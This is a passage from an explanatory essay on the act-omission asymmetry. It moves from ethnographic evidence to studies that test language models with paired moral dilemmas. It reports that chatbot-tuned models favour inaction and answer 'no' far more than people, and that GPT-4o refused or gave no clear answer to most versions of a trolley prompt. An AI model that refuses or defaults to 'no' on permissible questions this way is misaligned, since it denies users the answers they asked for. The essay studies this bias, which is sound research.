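They find the same mixture in the ethnographic record. In parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings failed crops and deaths whether or not the couple knew they were related. Yet the same people distinguish clearly between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and killing it on purpose. Another team searched an archive of ethnographies for rules that impose the same penalty for accidental and deliberate harm, and found them in 16 of the 38 societies with enough information. But these rules typically concerned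 homicide, where compensation may be meant to help the victim's family more than to judge the killer.

Barrett and Saxe give good reason not to rank whole cultures, but large differences remain in how people judge particular offences, and these could affect the act–omission asymmetry. Studies by Cushman and Young and by Jamison and colleagues found that Americans tend to see harm as more intended when someone acts to cause it than when someone lets it happen. Where intention counts for less, this tendency should add less to the blame for acting, so the asymmetry should be smaller. This might help explain the results from Mexico and Nicaragua, but to test it, researchers would need to measure the effect of intention and the act–omission asymmetry in the same communities.

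In the evidence so far, the contact principle seems to hold very widely but varies in strength. The intention principle has a smaller and steadier effect than contact does, though the Maya study did not separate the two. The action principle has the least evidence from outside industrial societies, and that evidence goes against it.

### Four ways to ask about a roommate

Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous amounts of human writing, so the models might reproduce human moral judgements. They are also convenient test subjects because a model can judge two versions of a story in separate sessions without remembering the first, which people can't do reliably.

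Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with three human samples of 285, 474 and 491 people. In moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Newer systems have since surpassed all four models.

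Someone who prefers inaction in one story may just prefer its outcome. To separate the two preferences, a researcher has to change what happens if nobody acts. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, your roommate needs help when you have an important call. You may already be on the call, so that helping means leaving it, or you may be sitting with your roommate, so that helping means staying where you are. A researcher can also ask two questions about each situation. The table shows how three people with simple habits would answer them.

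| Situation and question | Always helps | Always does nothing | Always says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call: do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call: do you stay instead of helping? | No | Yes | No |
| With your roommate: do you go to the call? | No | No | No |
| With your roommate: do you stay instead of going? | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who always does nothing and someone who always says no would give the same answer to the first question, and all of these habits lead to the same answer to the third. Across all four questions, though, each habit produces a different pattern of answers.

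The models preferred both inaction and the word "no". They chose the altruistic option in questions about helping others about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. The average of the two figures, about 75%, measures how much they favoured the altruistic outcome. Half the difference, about 25 percentage points, measures their preference for inaction. People chose the altruistic option about half the time in both cases, so their preference for inaction was close to zero.

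When Cheung and colleagues reversed the wording of everyday dilemmas, people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while the language models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points. In an early version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was an exception to the models' tendency to answer "no".

Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that people showed neither bias in the everyday dilemmas, which Cheung and colleagues had adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. So people who lean towards inaction in dilemmas about euthanasia or public health do not seem to have a general dislike of action in everyday life. This fits Baron and Ritov's later view that people mainly object to causing harm directly, because leaving a job or a phone call rarely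 harms anyone directly.

Cheung and colleagues use "omission bias" to mean choosing inaction whatever its outcome, whereas Baron uses it to mean judging harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. Cheung's measure is closer to the general preference for inaction in the CNI model, and someone could easily have one bias without the other.

To find out where the models' biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had been trained only to predict text. Another had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further, to work as a chatbot. The third, Centaur, had been trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no".

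This suggests that the biases come from training for chatbot use rather than from the original training text. However, the evidence covers only one family of models and does not show which part of the training is responsible. The version without fine-tuning might also seem unbiased only because it answered almost at random. Centaur is the better comparison, since its training should have made its answers more like people's.

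### Two versions of 218 dilemmas

Cheung and colleagues' first study had only 13 moral dilemmas. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test from an existing collection of difficult moral choices. In one example, you have hit a deer with your car and it is lying badly injured on the road. In the action version, a friend who knows how to kill it painlessly is waiting for your instruction, and you decide whether to have the friend do it. In the omission version, your friend is about to kill it, and you decide whether to stop this.

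Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should answer yes and then no, while someone who wants it to live should answer no and then yes. Answering no both times means choosing not to act, even though the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias and two yeses as action bias.

They used a language model to rewrite 657 dilemmas in this way. Another model then answered each dilemma as a follower of each of five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian deontology. The researchers kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least two of these simulated followers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. They tested eight models on these, and five more in an appendix.

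| Model | Inaction in both | Action in both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| *Appendix:* GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
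| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model chose inaction in both versions less often than the smaller one. Most models in the appendix are newer, but they did not do reliably better than the larger models in the main test. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose inaction in both versions less often than almost any other model, but it was far from consistent because it often made the opposite error of intervening in both.

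The percentages would be lower for moral dilemmas in general, because Lee and colleagues selected cases meant to bring out the bias. When they drew 218 dilemmas at random from all 657, the eight models chose inaction in both versions about 17% of the time on average, compared with 30% for the selected set.

Two noes are not always a contradiction, either. You might think it wrong to have the deer killed but also that you have no business stopping your friend, who may know better. Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties allows this combination. Lee and colleagues avoided stories in which a superior was about to act, so that a "no" would not just reflect obedience. But a friend's decision also deserves some respect. The test is cleaner in stories with only one decision-maker. In one such story, you either have not started to repay a debt to a relative or have already scheduled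 the transfer. It is harder to think of a principle by which you should not start the payment but should let a scheduled one go through.

Lee and colleagues also tried different instructions. Asking the eight models to reason step by step lowered the average rate of choosing inaction in both versions from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of choosing action in both from 6% to 14%. Asking them to state a moral principle first had a similar but smaller effect. Asking them to imagine the reversed situation before giving a final answer raised the rate of choosing inaction in both versions to 57%, so thinking about the other version evidently does not guarantee that the two answers will agree.

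### The word "no"

In all of Lee and colleagues' questions, "no" means doing nothing. This is a problem because a model that always answers "no" would choose inaction in both versions in the roommate table, even if it had no preference for inaction.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how large a bias towards answering yes or no can be. He gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and varied the question and the order of the possible answers. A consistent respondent who says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?". Huang measured departures from this consistency on a scale from −1 (always answering no) to 1 (always answering yes).

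With "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without extended reasoning. Part of this could be a preference for the last option on the page instead of the word itself. Let w be the pull of the word "yes" and p the pull of the first position. Then

score with "yes" first = w + p = −0.91

score with "no" first = w − p = −0.49

so w is −0.70 and p is −0.21. The model was drawn mostly to the word "no", and a little to whatever came last.

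Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose inaction in both versions of 18% of Lee and colleagues' dilemmas, and almost never chose action in both. A bias towards answering "no" could explain some of that 18%. The bias must have been much weaker with their wording, though, because the model chose the same outcome in both versions of 82% of the dilemmas.

Reversing the question does not reveal every bias. One version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored close to zero on the yes–no test, but it leaned strongly towards whichever option agreed with the question when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. He got more stable results when the models stated their decisions in their own words and a separate model classified them. Classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored, and the results matched the models' ratings of each option on numerical scales.

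Refusals can also look like a preference for inaction. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested GPT-4o with the prompt from an earlier experiment, which named the trolley problem and included the question "Should I pull the lever?" Of the responses, 14% were yes, and 69% were refusals or gave no clear answer. When Himmelreich described the scenario in full, every response was yes, and when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, 99% were yes. In the footbridge case, no wording produced a yes to pushing the man.

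Himmelreich treats these wordings as equivalent, but they are not quite, since a bystander may be permitted to turn the trolley without being obliged to. That difference cannot explain the effect of describing the scenario, because the question was still what one should do. He also found that only nine days earlier, the same version of the model had answered yes to the original prompt 30% of the time. A single percentage from a single prompt is therefore poor evidence of a model's moral principles.

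### What paired stories could show about people

Ritov and Baron had already reversed the default in 1992, using insurance policies, and the CNI model relies on something similar. The tests of language models add a count of each pattern of answers, which separates respondents who favour an outcome from those who favour inaction and those who favour action. Most human studies cannot make this count, because each participant sees only one version or can easily remember the other.

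If different people judge the two versions, a researcher knows only the share who would act in each. Let a be the share who say yes in the action version and o the share who say yes in the omission version. People who would act in both count towards a and o, people who would act in neither count towards neither, and everyone else counts once. So

a + o = 1 + (acts in both) − (acts in neither)

and therefore

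(acts in neither) − (acts in both) = 1 − a − o

Studies that give each version of a dilemma to a separate group can measure the difference between the two biases but not the size of either. Grok 4.3 chose inaction in both versions of 12% of the dilemmas and action in both versions of 15%. It therefore favoured different outcomes in the two versions of more than a quarter of the dilemmas, but the averages alone would show a difference of only 3 percentage points, which would suggest that the default hardly mattered.

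The same could be true of people. When the average preference for inaction is close to zero, as in the everyday dilemmas and many studies with the CNI model, it might mean that few people care about the default, or that some lean towards inaction and about as many towards action. Connolly and Reb thought the second was true of vaccination.

To find out, researchers would have to show the same people both versions, ideally weeks apart, as Hauser and colleagues did with Ned and Oscar. They would also have to repeat some stories unchanged to see how often people change their answers anyway. Someone with no settled view who tossed a coin each time would choose inaction in both versions a quarter of the time and action in both another quarter, without having any bias. Asking for reasons would help to distinguish people who prefer to do nothing from those who think a friend's decision is not theirs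 to overrule. Lee and colleagues tested no people, so there is no human figure yet to compare with the models' 6% to 55%.
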